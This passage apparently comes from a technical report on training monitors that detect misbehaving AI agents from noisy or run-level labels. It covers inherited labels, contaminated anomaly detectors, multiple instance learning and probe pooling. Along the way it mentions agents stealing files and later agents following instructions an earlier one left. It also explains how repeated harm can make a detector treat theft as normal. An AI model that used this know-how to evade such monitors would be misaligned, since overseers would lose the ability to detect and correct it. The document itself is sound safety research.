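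Jain and colleagues tested their conversions on 12 datasets with known labels, hiding or falsifying some of the labels and repeating each experiment 50 times. They report that the conversions worked, but they made at most 25% of the positive labels false, whereas inheritance makes 95% of positive labels false.

The usual way to estimate *a* and *b* is to draw random windows from each label group and have someone judge them carefully, without seeing the original labels or the monitor's scores. If the developer audits 500 of the 10,000 windows with inherited "harmful" labels, about 25 will turn out to be harmful. By chance, the estimate of 1 − *a* will typically be off by about one percentage point, giving 4% or 6% instead of 5%. Even with an error this small, the corrected AUROC for a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.88.

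Dividing by 0.05 also multiplies the sampling error in the measured AUROC by 20. With all 100,000 windows, that error is about 0.003 before the conversion and about 0.06 after it. The real sampling error is probably larger, since windows from the same run are not independent.

Harmful windows that the reviewers missed are hard to find. An audit of 1,000 windows labelled "benign" contains two harmful ones on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Auditing the alarms takes much less work, because the perfect monitor raises only 200 on windows labelled "benign". A careful reader who corrected those labels would raise measured precision from 60% to 100%. Auditing alarms cannot reveal harm that the monitor missed, so estimating the detection rate still requires a sample of windows without alarms.

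The auditors also need to see more than the first reviewers did. If they read the same incomplete log and look for the same things, they'll probably overlook the same 200 windows and conclude that *b* is zero.

Once some windows have been audited, the developer can test the monitor on them directly. With 25 harmful windows and several hundred benign ones, this test would estimate an AUROC of 0.8 to within roughly 0.05, about as accurate as the conversion. It also doesn't require harmful windows to look the same in both label groups, or benign windows to do so, and therefore seems the better choice for agents.

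Menon and colleagues describe a way to estimate the flip rates without an audit. In the first noise model, *q* ranges from r₋ to 1 − r₊ if some windows are certain to be benign and others certain to be harmful. The lowest score is then an estimate of r₋, and the highest is an estimate of 1 − r₊. With the reviewers' labels, for example, no score should exceed 0.6. Because a few odd scores can distort the extremes, Menon and colleagues suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead. This would fail in the worked example, where only 0.5% of windows are harmful, so the 99th percentile would fall among the benign ones.

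### The cost in data

A classifier needs more data to learn the ranking from wrong labels, even if those labels leave the ranking intact in theory. For example, the average of a feature such as the number of outgoing connections in a window might differ by *d* between harmful and benign windows. It then differs by only (1 − *a* − *b*)*d* between windows labeled harmful and those labeled benign, because each group contains some windows of the other kind. With inherited labels, this difference is *d*/20.

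The random error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of windows. Measuring a difference one-twentieth the size with the same relative accuracy requires an error one-twentieth the size, which takes 20² = 400 times as many windows.

Inheritance supplies 10,000 windows labelled harmful instead of 500, but this makes up for only part of the loss. The 10,000 windows are about as useful for estimating this difference as 10,000/400 = 25 harmful windows with correct labels, so the developer would learn more from 30 harmful windows found by hand.

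With the reviewers' labels, the difference shrinks by only 0.2%. The main problem is that the classifier learns from 300 examples of harm instead of 500.

The same factor appears in an upper limit that Menon and colleagues prove on how far a classifier's AUROC can fall short of the best possible. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*), so inheritance makes it 20 times as large. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that train directly for AUROC. These methods can converge on the right ranking without being given *a* and *b*, but impure label groups still hurt them when data is limited.

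### When the errors depend on what is in the window

Inherited labels break the assumption behind all these formulas. All 9,500 false-harmful labels belong to the 100 bad runs, and windows from the same run share details such as file names, network addresses, the task and the agent's habits. A classifier can match the labels by learning these details instead of learning to recognize harm.

Suppose a classifier recognises every bad run in the worked example and gives all of its windows the same high score. Measured against inherited labels, its AUROC is 1.000 and its precision is 100%, while the perfect monitor's AUROC is 0.525. Measured against correct labels, 95% of the classifier's alarms are false. Its AUROC is still 0.952 because the 90,000 windows from good runs score below the harmful ones, but the classifier cannot show where in a run the harm occurs.

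A developer can sometimes detect this problem from the formula. Converting the measured 1.000, for example, gives an impossible "true" AUROC of 10.5. If inherited labels produce a measured AUROC clearly above 0.525, the classifier must be using some difference between bad and good runs other than the harm. A more direct check is to calculate AUROC within each bad run, using audited windows, because a classifier that only distinguishes bad runs from good ones will score 0.5 there.

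If agents misbehave mostly on certain tasks, a classifier could score well by recognising the task rather than the misbehaviour, and telemetry contains plenty of information about the task. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the system calls and network traffic of every process an agent starts and summarises each run as a graph of commands, files and hosts. These graphs distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons.

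A monitor can also score well just by recognising which agent produced a run. In AISI's hacking exercise, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever it recognised Mythos 5 would have flagged 90% of the bad runs and 30% of the good ones, for an AUROC of 0.80 on runs. It would not help anyone decide which of Mythos 5's runs to investigate, because it would flag all of them, and it would miss the next model that misbehaves.

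Reviewers' labels cause another problem, because the harm that reviewers miss tends to be inconspicuous. Suppose a monitor learns to detect the 300 conspicuous harmful windows that reviewers caught, but scores the 200 they missed no differently from ordinary work. Tested on the reviewers' labels, it has an AUROC of 1.000, a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 100%. Its true AUROC is 0.8 and its true detection rate is 60%. The perfect monitor has an AUROC of 0.999 and a precision of 60% on the same test, so a developer comparing the two would pick the worse monitor.

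Errors that depend on a record's content don't always spoil the ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies flip rates that vary from item to item. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines medical data in which patients often count as healthy because nobody tested them, and restates conditions under which training for AUROC still leads to the right ranking. For reviewers who make no false accusations, the conditions are that the chance of missing harm depends only on *p* and never rises as *p* rises. Reviewers who overlook mainly the doubtful cases would meet these conditions.

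Agents can easily produce cases that violate these conditions. Suppose uploads that look routine are 90% likely to be theft, and reviewers miss nine in ten of the thefts. The classifier then learns a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If bursts of failed logins are 30% likely to be an attack, and reviewers miss one in ten of the attacks, it learns 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and ranks the logins above the uploads. More data labeled the same way will not correct this ranking. Methods for estimating how well any monitor could do have a similar limitation. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) presents one that handles some kinds of corrupted labels, but not arbitrary errors that depend on a record's content.

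### A benchmark of detectors with poor labels

In practice, the harm from wrong labels also depends on the classifier. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 algorithms on 61 datasets in more than 700,000 experiments. Its benchmark, WSADBench, contains 47 tables of numerical data from fields such as network intrusion, medicine and industrial faults, along with ten image or text datasets and four video datasets. The share of anomalies in the tables ranges from 0.03% to almost 40%. None of the datasets contains activity records from AI agents.

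Yao and colleagues varied how many anomalies had labels, whether labels applied to single items or whole groups, and how many labels were wrong. They ran every algorithm with its default settings and, for each kind of data, the same features. They report both AUROC and AUCPR, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. AUCPR is roughly the average precision over all detection rates, so unlike AUROC it falls when anomalies are rare.

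Specialised anomaly detectors had an advantage only when labels were extremely scarce. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, one such detector, DevNet, had an AUCPR of 0.555 on the tables, compared with 0.521 for CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier built from decision trees. With all anomalies labelled, CatBoost scored 0.883 and DevNet 0.722. TabPFN and LimiX, two large models pretrained to classify tabular data, scored 0.900 and 0.903.

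Yao and colleagues randomly flipped training labels in the tables from normal to anomalous, from anomalous to normal, or both. Every algorithm lost more accuracy from false-harmful labels (normal items labeled anomalous) than from false-benign ones (anomalous items labeled normal). Yao and colleagues explain that false-harmful labels corrupt the pattern of anomalies that a detector learns, while false-benign labels only remove some examples of it.

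Class imbalance may explain much of this result, because Yao and colleagues appear to have applied the same error rates to both classes, and normal items are the large majority. If 10% of the benign labels in the worked example flipped, there would be 9,950 false "harmful" labels alongside 500 true ones, so *a* would be 0.95. If 10% of the harmful labels flipped, only 50 of the 99,550 "benign" labels would be false, so *b* would be 0.0005. The first error shrinks the signal about 20-fold and the second barely changes it, whatever the algorithm. The finding is useful to a developer choosing a labelling rule, but it doesn't show that one false-harmful label hurts more than one false-benign label.

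TabPFN's accuracy hardly changed until both kinds of error were very common, and then it fell sharply. The accuracy of DeepSAD, a specialised detector, declined earlier and more steadily. The results for LimiX are unclear, because the main text describes a sharp decline at lower noise levels, while the appendix describes a plateau like TabPFN's.

Yao and colleagues then tried Cleanlab, a tool that finds probable label errors automatically, on 12 of the algorithms. These are the average changes in AUCPR, in percentage points, for some of them:

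| Algorithm | After cleaning false-harmful labels | After cleaning false-benign labels |
|---|---|---|
| SOEL-NTL | +9.61 | +0.87 |
| TabM | +8.17 | +0.80 |
| FTTransformer | +2.13 | +0.41 |
| DeepSAD | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| CatBoost | −1.56 | −0.46 |
| DevNet | −1.71 | +0.02 |
| TabPFN | −3.16 | −0.43 |

With false-harmful labels, cleaning helped five of the 12 algorithms and harmed seven. The algorithms most sensitive to these labels gained the most. Yao and colleagues suggest that cleaning removes correctly labelled but difficult examples, which the more robust algorithms need. With false-benign labels, cleaning changed each algorithm's performance by less than one percentage point. Automatic cleaning therefore looks like a poor default for a robust classifier and does little about harmful records labelled benign. Other methods of handling wrong labels change the training itself.

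The experiments with randomly flipped labels probably understate the damage that inherited labels and incomplete review do to monitors for agents. They do reproduce the proportions seen when harm is rare, where flipping a modest share of benign labels can make false "harmful" labels far outnumber true ones. But random flips don't depend on content, so a classifier can't learn to associate them with a particular run, agent or task, and the anomalies that lose their label are as conspicuous as the rest.

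Two other experiments in the benchmark are closer to the situation of a developer who has examples only of the harm that reviewers noticed. In one, Yao and colleagues trained detectors on obvious anomalies and tested them on a mixture that included subtler, unfamiliar kinds. The specialised detectors did best when all the test anomalies were of familiar kinds, but fell behind CatBoost and the pretrained models as the share of unfamiliar ones grew. On a dataset of flawed metal nuts, DevNet gave the unfamiliar flaws scores close to zero.

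The other experiment used inherited labels. Yao and colleagues copied each training video's single label to all of its segments, then tested the trained models against correct labels for single frames. DeepSAD, trained on the copied labels, reached an average AUCPR of 0.453 over the four video collections. AR-Net, which is designed to learn from one label per video, reached 0.441, but it came first when the features came from a different network. Inherited labels therefore did less harm than the formulas might suggest, although DeepSAD's results ranged from 0.19 on one collection to 0.70 on another.

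Yao and colleagues also built artificial groups of ten items from the tables, with one to four anomalies in each bad group. On average, 75% of the "anomalous" labels that items inherited from their group were false, compared with 95% in the worked example. TabPFN, trained on the inherited labels, scored 0.260, slightly higher than the 0.252 scored by a method designed for group labels. This experiment cannot test whether a classifier would learn to recognise bad runs, because the normal items in good and bad groups came from the same pool.

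## Anomaly detectors trained on activity that contains unnoticed harm

An anomaly detector trains only on windows that somebody believes to be benign, so it avoids some of the problems with labels, and false-harmful labels affect it little. In the worked example, inherited labels are nearly useless for training a classifier, but they give an anomaly detector 90,000 harmless windows from good runs to train on. They exclude only 9,500 windows of ordinary work from the bad runs.

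False-benign labels are more dangerous because they leave harmful activity in the training set. In the worked example, the reviewers mislabel 200 harmful windows as benign, which makes 0.2% of the training set harmful. If the developer has no labels and trains on everything, the share is 0.5%. Whether such small shares matter depends on how the detector represents normal activity and how repetitive the hidden harm is.

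### Four ways to model normal activity

Most detectors measure how unusual a window is in one of four ways:

- A reconstruction detector compresses each window into a few numbers and rebuilds the window from them. The score is the difference between the window *x* and its copy *x̂*, for example ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². The network learns to copy common patterns well and tends to copy unfamiliar ones badly.
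- A density detector gives a high score to a window that has few training windows near it. A simple version uses the distance to the *k*-th nearest training window.
- An isolation detector, such as isolation forest, splits the data at random values of random features until each window stands alone. Unusual windows need fewer splits, and fewer splits mean a higher score.
- A one-class detector, such as Deep SVDD, trains a network φ to map all training windows close to a fixed centre *c*. The score is ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖².

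All four measure rarity, and they detect harm only as far as harm is rare and looks different from ordinary work.

### How hidden harm becomes normal

Suppose one training window shows an agent sending out a password file, and nobody noticed. The developer trains a reconstruction detector by repeatedly adjusting the network to lower its average error over all training windows, including this one. Adjustments that help the network reconstruct the theft more accurately also lower the theft's anomaly score. After enough of these adjustments, the network can reconstruct a similar theft just as well, so the new theft scores low and raises no alarm.

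The same window affects the other detectors similarly. In a density detector, a later theft has a close neighbour. An isolation detector has to separate the theft from a similar record, and a one-class network learns to map both near the centre. A separate problem arises if the developer also sets the alarm threshold on contaminated data.

How much unnoticed harm in the training data damages a detector depends on how flexible the detector is. A very rigid detector might score each window by its distance from the average training window. If the harmful windows lie at distance *D* from the average benign window and make up a fraction *b* of the training data, they shift the overall average towards them by *bD*. At 0.2%, this shift is negligible. Even at 25%, the harmful windows still score about 0.75*D*, compared with 0.25*D* for an average benign window. But such a rigid detector cannot model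 an agent that edits code in one run and books flights in the next. A network flexible enough to model both can also learn to treat a small cluster of harmful windows as normal.

The number of times a harmful action is repeated in the training set matters at least as much as the overall share of harmful activity. Suppose a density detector scores each window of activity by its distance to the fifth-nearest training window. If the training set contains only one file theft, the fifth neighbour of a new theft is still a distant, ordinary window, and the anomaly score stays high. If five training windows show the agent sending out files in the same way, a new theft of that kind has those five as its nearest neighbours, and its score falls almost to zero. Five windows make up only 0.005% of a training set of 100,000, and a single bad run can produce all five.

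Isolation forest is less sensitive to this because it normally builds each tree from 256 randomly chosen windows. If 0.5% of windows are harmful, each sample contains 1.3 of them on average, so even 500 identical thefts rarely form a cluster within a tree. At 10%, each sample would contain about 26, and separating one from the rest would take many more splits.

In *Fascinating Supervisory Signals and Where to Find Them*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a reason why rare anomalies in the training data may do little damage to a neural network detector. They calculate that, in a simplified network with random starting weights, a group of training items affects the weights in proportion to the number of items in it. With 99,500 benign windows and 500 harmful ones, the benign windows have 199 times the effect, so the network learns ordinary activity first.

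That calculation assumes that the items within a group pull in roughly the same direction, which is more accurate for repeated harm than for varied harm. The combined pull of 500 harmful windows is 500 times that of a single window if they all show the same action, but only about √500, or 22, times if they pull in unrelated directions. The network should learn repeated harm much sooner as a result. The advantage of ordinary windows can also shrink during training, because the network has little error left to correct on windows it already copies well.

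*SIGL* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2020) provides a naturally occurring example, although with harmless activity. It trained reconstruction detectors on records of software installations. A few of the OneDrive recordings also contained an update, but too few for the detector to learn, so it still ranked update processes among the most anomalous. Updates were more common in the Firefox recordings, and the problem was less severe there. Unnoticed harm should likewise look anomalous to a detector while it is rare in the training records, and more normal as it becomes common.

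### What happened when researchers contaminated the training data

Han and colleagues also tested contamination directly. They had trained a separate detector for each program on installations from 141 company computers and tested them on 625 installers containing real malware. They then replaced or mixed 5% to 25% of each training set with malware from the test set and retrained the detectors. In most cases, AUROC stayed above 0.90 even at 25%. Detection worsened more for programs whose normal installation was already hard to learn, such as Firefox.

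The contaminating malware also stayed in the test set, so the detectors had to flag some of the samples they had trained on. This should make the test harder and the result more impressive, but the task otherwise favoured the detectors. Installing a particular program is a narrow procedure that barely changes between computers, and with clean training data the scores of benign and malicious installers did not overlap for any program. For Notepad++, the lowest malicious score was about 100 times the highest benign one. With a gap that large, contamination can lower the malicious scores a great deal before they overlap with the benign ones.

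Xu and colleagues found less resistance to contamination. They compared eight detectors on tables of data from medicine, network intrusion and other fields, with anomalies making up 2% to 10% of the training data. They used half of the anomalies for contamination and the other half for testing, so the detectors had not trained on the test anomalies. Accuracy generally fell as contamination rose, although not smoothly. It hardly changed on two collections of customer reviews, but they point out that the detectors had never worked well there. Even with clean training data, their own method had an AUROC of only 0.61 and 0.66 on these collections. When contamination hardly changes a detector's accuracy, the reason may only be that its accuracy was already low.

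Another of their experiments suggests that agents are a harder case than installers. They used small pictures of clothing and increased the number of garment types that counted as normal from one to nine. AUROC fell by more than 30% for the reconstruction detectors and by about 10% for the method of Xu and colleagues. The training data was meant to be clean, so the drop came from variety alone. An agent that carries out many kinds of task also produces varied normal activity, which leaves a smaller gap between benign and harmful scores even before contamination narrows it further.

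### Adding a few labelled anomalies

A developer who knows of a few incidents can use them to counteract the hidden ones. Pang, Shen and van den Hengel (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, introduced DevNet, the specialised detector that Yao and colleagues later included in their benchmark. It treats all unlabelled items as normal and adds a small set of known anomalies. Let *d* be an item's score, measured in standard deviations from a reference value for normal items. Training minimises

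|*d*| for an unlabelled item, and max(0, 5 − *d*) for a labelled anomaly.

Training therefore pushes the scores of unlabelled items towards 0 and those of labelled anomalies up to 5. When several items look identical to the network but only some are labelled anomalous, they all get the same score. Both penalties are linear, so the total penalty is smallest at 0 if the unlabelled items have more total weight and at 5 if the labelled anomalies do.

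DevNet draws half of every training batch from the known anomalies. The worked example has 30 labelled windows and 99,970 unlabelled ones, so each labelled window counts as much as about 3,300 unlabelled ones. One known theft could therefore outweigh thousands of unnoticed copies. But if none of the 30 resembles a certain kind of harm, nothing directly opposes the pull of its scores towards 0, and repeated examples of that harm damage training as much as before.

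Pang and colleagues compared DevNet, which they trained with 30 labelled anomalies, with isolation forest, which uses no labels. At 2% contamination, DevNet's AUCPR averaged 0.574 over nine datasets, compared with 0.140 for isolation forest. As contamination rose from 0% to 20%, all the neural detectors lost accuracy, though DevNet remained the best of them on average and kept a large lead over isolation forest. That lead is stronger evidence for the value of the 30 labels than for DevNet's resistance to contamination.

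Related methods train on pairs of windows. They assign a high value to a pair of known anomalies, a middle value to a known anomaly and an unlabelled window, and a low value to two unlabelled windows. This yields far more training examples from a few incidents, but it also increases the errors. If 2% of unlabelled windows are hidden anomalies, about 4% (1 − 0.98²) of the pairs of unlabelled windows contain at least one. These methods score a new window by averaging over many pairs to limit the effect of any one bad pair.

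The most recent of these experiments, *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points to the opposite conclusion about DevNet. It used time series such as server measurements, heartbeats and brain activity. With 2% contamination and ten labelled anomalies per class, DevNet's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.50 on all eight datasets, compared with an average of 0.92 in its original tests at the same contamination. On two datasets, the AUROC was within 0.01 of 0.50 in every repetition, which looks more like a failure to train at all than an effect of contamination. The data, network and training schedule differed from those in the original tests, so the percentage of contamination is a poor basis for comparing experiments.

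Zhou and colleagues then raised contamination of the training data from 2% to 10%, removing the contaminating anomalies from the test set. The seven other methods grew steadily worse. Zhou and colleagues say this happened because these methods accepted test anomalies as normal if they resembled the hidden ones. Their own method, IMPACT, was much more stable and even improved on two sets of server measurements. It searches for the hidden anomalies and uses them as additional examples of harm. One of the two sets has only 1,043 training windows, so 2% contamination means about 21 hidden anomalies, roughly twice the ten labeled ones.

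None of these experiments used records from AI agents. Their contamination rates are 10 to 125 times the 0.2% that the reviewers leave in the worked example, so they look like a severe test. But the researchers drew their hidden anomalies from a varied pool, while a misbehaving agent may repeat one successful trick many times. In AISI's incident, later agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left. A small amount of repeated harm could therefore weaken a detector more than these results suggest.

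### Removing suspicious windows before training

If hidden harm is unusual, a developer can try to find and discard it before training the final detector. *Anomaly Detection over Noisy Data using Learned Probability Distributions* (Eskin, 2000) describes an early method for this and applies it to traces of Unix system calls. The method assumes that a share λ of the records comes from an anomalous distribution A and the rest from a normal distribution M. All records start in M. The method moves one record at a time to A and recalculates how probable the whole dataset is. If the probability rises enough, the record stays in A. Otherwise it goes back to M.

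Ignoring the small change in M after each move, and requiring no minimum rise, a record *x* ends up in A if

λ × P_A(*x*) > (1 − λ) × P_M(*x*).

Suppose there are 100 kinds of window and A assigns each the same probability, P_A = 0.01. With λ = 0.005 and 100,000 windows, the method removes any kind that occurs about five times or fewer. It would remove a one-off theft and an unusual but legitimate job that the agent did three times, but keep a theft repeated 50 times.

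Trimming applies the same idea to any detector. The developer trains it on all the windows, discards the highest-scoring ones and trains again, perhaps several times. Suppose the developer discards the top 1% of the 99,700 windows that the reviewers passed, and this removes 120 of the 200 hidden harmful ones. Contamination falls from 0.2% to 0.08%, but the developer also loses 877 benign windows. If the hidden harm is repetitive and already scores low, the 997 discarded windows are all benign and contamination rises slightly. The discarded benign windows also tend to be rare kinds of work, like the OneDrive updates, so the final detector is likely to raise false alarms on them.

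IMPACT tries to avoid this by asking how each training window affects the detector's errors elsewhere, instead of how unusual the window is. It uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing one training item without retraining the network. For a training window *z* and a validation window *v*, the influence is

I(*z*, *v*) = −∇L(*v*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*),

where L is the loss, ∇L shows how it changes with the network's weights, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. If the sum of I over all validation windows is positive, removing *z* should lower the validation loss. IMPACT then treats *z* as a hidden anomaly and changes its label from normal to anomalous.

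Zhou and colleagues compared this with simpler treatments of the suspected windows, at 2% contamination. Averaged over the eight datasets, the results were:

| Treatment of suspected windows | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave them labelled normal | 0.680 |
| Remove them | 0.710 |
| Relabel them as anomalous | 0.719 |
| Relabel randomly chosen windows instead | 0.654 |

Most of the benefit came from removing the suspected windows, and nearly half of that came from a single dataset of brain recordings. Relabelling added less than one percentage point on average, smaller than the variation between repeated runs on most of the datasets. Relabelling the wrong windows was worse than doing nothing. Removal seems safer for a developer who is unsure which windows are harmful.

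The validation windows are a weak point because Zhou and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training data for validation, which can also include hidden anomalies labelled normal. If an agent repeats the same theft many times, some copies will be in the training part and others in the validation part. Training on one copy then helps the network match the wrong labels on the validation copies, which lowers that training copy's influence score and makes it look useful. Having an expert check the validation windows would help, though the expert could still overlook the same harm as the original reviewers. Automatic cleaning also did little about false-benign labels in Yao and colleagues' benchmark.

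### Voting among models from different periods

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed cleaning the training data with many small models instead of relying on a single contaminated detector. The method divides network traffic into slices of time and trains a model on each slice. It then runs every model on all the training data and discards the items that enough of the models flag as abnormal. This works if an attack affects only a few slices, because most of the models are then trained without it and can flag it.

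The assumption is doubtful within a single run of an agent. Take a run of 100 windows with harm in five of them at random positions, and cut it into five slices of 20. The probability that a slice contains no harm is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32,

so about 68% of slices contain some. In 92% of such runs, at least three of the five slices do, and most of the voters are contaminated.

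A contaminated model can still catch some harmful windows. If the five windows show five unrelated kinds of harm, each is new to four of the five models, and the vote can still be correct. If the agent does the same thing each time, most of the models have trained on it and will probably accept it. But if the five windows are consecutive, they fall into a single slice 83% of the time and never into more than two, so most models stay uncontaminated even if the harm is identical.

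Dividing the windows into 11 or more shorter slices guarantees that most slices are clean, because five harmful windows can contaminate at most five of them. But each model then has only about nine windows to train on, so it will flag most ordinary work as abnormal.

A more promising approach is to train models on different runs and have them vote. In the worked example, 10% of runs are bad, so with one model per run, 90% of the models train on clean data. Pooling runs gives each model more data but quickly reduces the share of models trained only on clean runs. If each model trains on ten runs, about 65% of the models (1 − 0.9¹⁰) have at least one bad run in their data. If only one run in 20,000 is bad, a model can train on 1,000 runs and still have a 95% chance that all of them are clean. Voting is therefore better suited to agents that misbehave very rarely than to agents that misbehave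 in 10% of runs.

Cretu and colleagues also suggested combining models from different sites, which could expose an attack that lasts throughout one site's training period. For agents, the developer would combine models from different deployments. Both this and voting between runs require the models to be trained on similar ordinary work. A model trained on runs that edit code will flag a travel-booking agent's normal activity as abnormal, and the vote would discard much of it. The developer could hold a separate vote for each task, as long as most runs of that task are clean. They won't be if the task itself provokes the misbehaviour, for instance because the instructions leave the agent no legitimate way to finish.

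## Learning from labels on whole runs

An anomaly detector trained only on good runs learns nothing from the bad ones, and a classifier trained on labels that windows inherit from their runs treats 9,500 benign windows as harmful. Multiple instance learning uses both kinds of run but assumes less about the bad ones. It treats each run as a bag of windows, which is harmful if at least one window is harmful and benign otherwise.

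Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, call this the standard assumption. The assumption comes from drug research, where a molecule can take many shapes and chemists can observe whether the molecule has an effect, but not which shape produced the effect. It fits agents well if a single forbidden event makes a run unsafe, as in *Beyond Task Completion*.

During training, the monitor gives each window *i* a probability *pᵢ* of being harmful, and a pooling function combines these into one probability P for the run. With Y = 1 for a bad run and Y = 0 for a good one, training minimises the sum over all runs of

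−[Y log P + (1 − Y) log(1 − P)].

Nobody has to label a window, yet the result is a monitor that scores windows.

### What each pooling function does in training

The loss corrects only the run's score, and the pooling function divides that correction among the windows. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes the division as proportional to each window's responsibility for the run's score. The table shows five common pooling functions applied to a run of 100 windows, where *zᵢ* is the window's logit, ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)). Log-sum-exp pooling produces a logit for the run.

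| Pooling | Formula | Run score, all windows at 1% | Run score, five windows at 90% and the rest at 1% | Windows that training corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max *pᵢ* | 1% | 90% | only the highest-scoring one |
| Noisy-or | 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*) | 63% | over 99.9% | all, high-scoring ones most |
| Log-sum-exp, λ = 6 | (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λ*zᵢ*) | 2% | 92% | mostly the highest-scoring ones |
| Attention | Σ *wᵢpᵢ*, with learned weights | 1% | 1% to 90% | all, in proportion to *wᵢ* |
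| Mean | (1/100) Σ *pᵢ* | 1% | 5% | all equally |

The maximum follows the standard assumption exactly, but it wastes data. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), which studies sounds in recordings, points out that if an event occurs several times, the model may miss every occurrence except the one with the top score. In the worked example, at least four of the five harmful windows in a bad run get no correction on a given pass. Early in training, when scores are close to random, the top window of a bad run is benign 95% of the time, so training usually raises the score of ordinary work. Good runs undo this mistake only if they contain the same kind of work.

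Noisy-or looks better founded because, if windows are harmful independently of one another, it gives the exact probability P that at least one of them is harmful. On a good run, training lowers each window's logit in proportion to *pᵢ*, the window's predicted probability of harm, as if every window had been labelled benign. On a bad run, training raises each logit in proportion to *pᵢ*(1 − P)/P, which shrinks toward zero as P approaches 1.

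Noisy-or can combine low window scores into a high run score, even when the run is clean. If the monitor gives each window of a clean 100-window run a 1% chance of harm, the run scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%. A clean run of 1,000 such windows scores 99.996%. To keep a 100-window run below 5%, the windows would have to score about 0.05% each. Noisy-or also treats the windows as independent, which they rarely are. If an agent runs the same test suite a hundred times, noisy-or counts the same evidence a hundred times. High starting scores also weaken training on bad runs, because a run that already scores 63% before the monitor has detected any harm provides less training signal for finding it.

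*Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) questions the use of noisy-or for sequences, partly because neighbouring steps are correlated. It adds that although the maximum directly corrects only one step, a network that passes information between steps can spread that correction to others. Noisy-or can also fail numerically, as *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) mentions, because a product of many small numbers can round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens with 150 windows at 50% each. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying avoids the problem.

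Log-sum-exp is a softer maximum. With λ = 6, a window whose logit is 0.5 below the highest gets about 5% of the correction that the top window gets, and windows with equal scores get equal corrections. A smaller λ spreads the correction more evenly. But the formula in the table sums over the windows without dividing by their number, so longer runs score higher even when their windows look the same.

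The mean has the opposite fault to the maximum. Five windows scored at 90% barely change it, and in a bad run, training with it raises the scores of benign and harmful windows alike, much as training on inherited labels does. Attention can in principle learn any weighting between the mean and the maximum, but it learns its weights from the same run labels, so it can put weight on a detail that merely accompanies harm.

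### Pooling over tokens in activation probes

Training a probe on a language model's activations poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the model produces activations for each token, or word fragment. A linear probe multiplies the activations *aₛ* at token *s* by a learned direction θ to get a score θᵀ*aₛ*, and then has to pool the scores into one for the conversation.

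*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. It pooled across tokens using the mean, the maximum, a softmax-weighted average, attention, the last token alone, and the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in each window of *T* neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

Rolling means look attractive for monitoring agents. Suppose a run has 20,000 tokens, and the 40 tokens of a theft score 1 while all others score 0. The mean over the run is 0.002, too small to notice. The maximum is 1, but one stray high-scoring token in an honest run would also give 1. With a rolling mean over *T* = 40 tokens, the theft still scores 1, while the stray token scores at most 0.025. However, the developer has to guess roughly how long the harmful passages are.

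"Maximum" means two different things in this literature. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* takes the highest token score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes each activation's maximum across tokens, then applies the probe to the result. That result can combine values from tokens thousands of places apart, so the score can't be traced to a single token. Averaging before or after applying the probe gives the same score, because the probe is linear. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token before averaging, so it can also draw a heat map of where in the text the probe responded.

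No pooling method works best on every task. When *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for themes in text, the last token worked best for environmental themes and the maximum worked best for social and governance themes. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) trained probes on about 250,000 short stories. The mean did poorly there, and softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token. Weighting every token by a linear score worked best by far.

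The SimpleStories probes also beat chance on a network with random weights, so some of their accuracy came from the wording of the stories rather than anything the model had learned. Developers of probes for agents could run the same check with little extra work. The ranking of pooling methods probably won't carry over to agent runs, which are much longer than a short story and may contain only a few harmful tokens.

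### What independence would buy

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed that learning from bags can be as feasible as learning from single items with errors in one direction. The argument is short. Assume that all windows, in good and bad runs alike, are independent draws from one distribution, and that a share π of them is harmful. Pick one window at random from each run of *r* windows and give it the run's label. A harmful window always gets the label "harmful", because it makes its own run bad. A benign window gets that label only if at least one of the other *r* − 1 windows is harmful, which has probability

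r₋ = 1 − (1 − π)^(*r* − 1).

This is the first noise model from earlier, with r₊ = 0, so the ranking of windows is preserved and a learner that tolerates such errors can recover it. Blum and Kalai also gave a faster method for monitors that flag a window when all of its *d* features lie within certain ranges. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of *d*²*r*/ε² runs to reach an error of ε, so doubling the length of the runs about doubles the number needed.

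Agents do not produce independent windows. With π = 0.5% and *r* = 100, independent draws would put harm in 39% of runs, usually in only one window per run. In the worked example, the same amount of harm is concentrated in 10% of runs. This lowers r₋ from 39% to 9.5%, which in that respect makes the labels better than under independence. But the errors now all fall on windows from the bad runs, so a classifier can again learn to recognise those runs instead of the harm.

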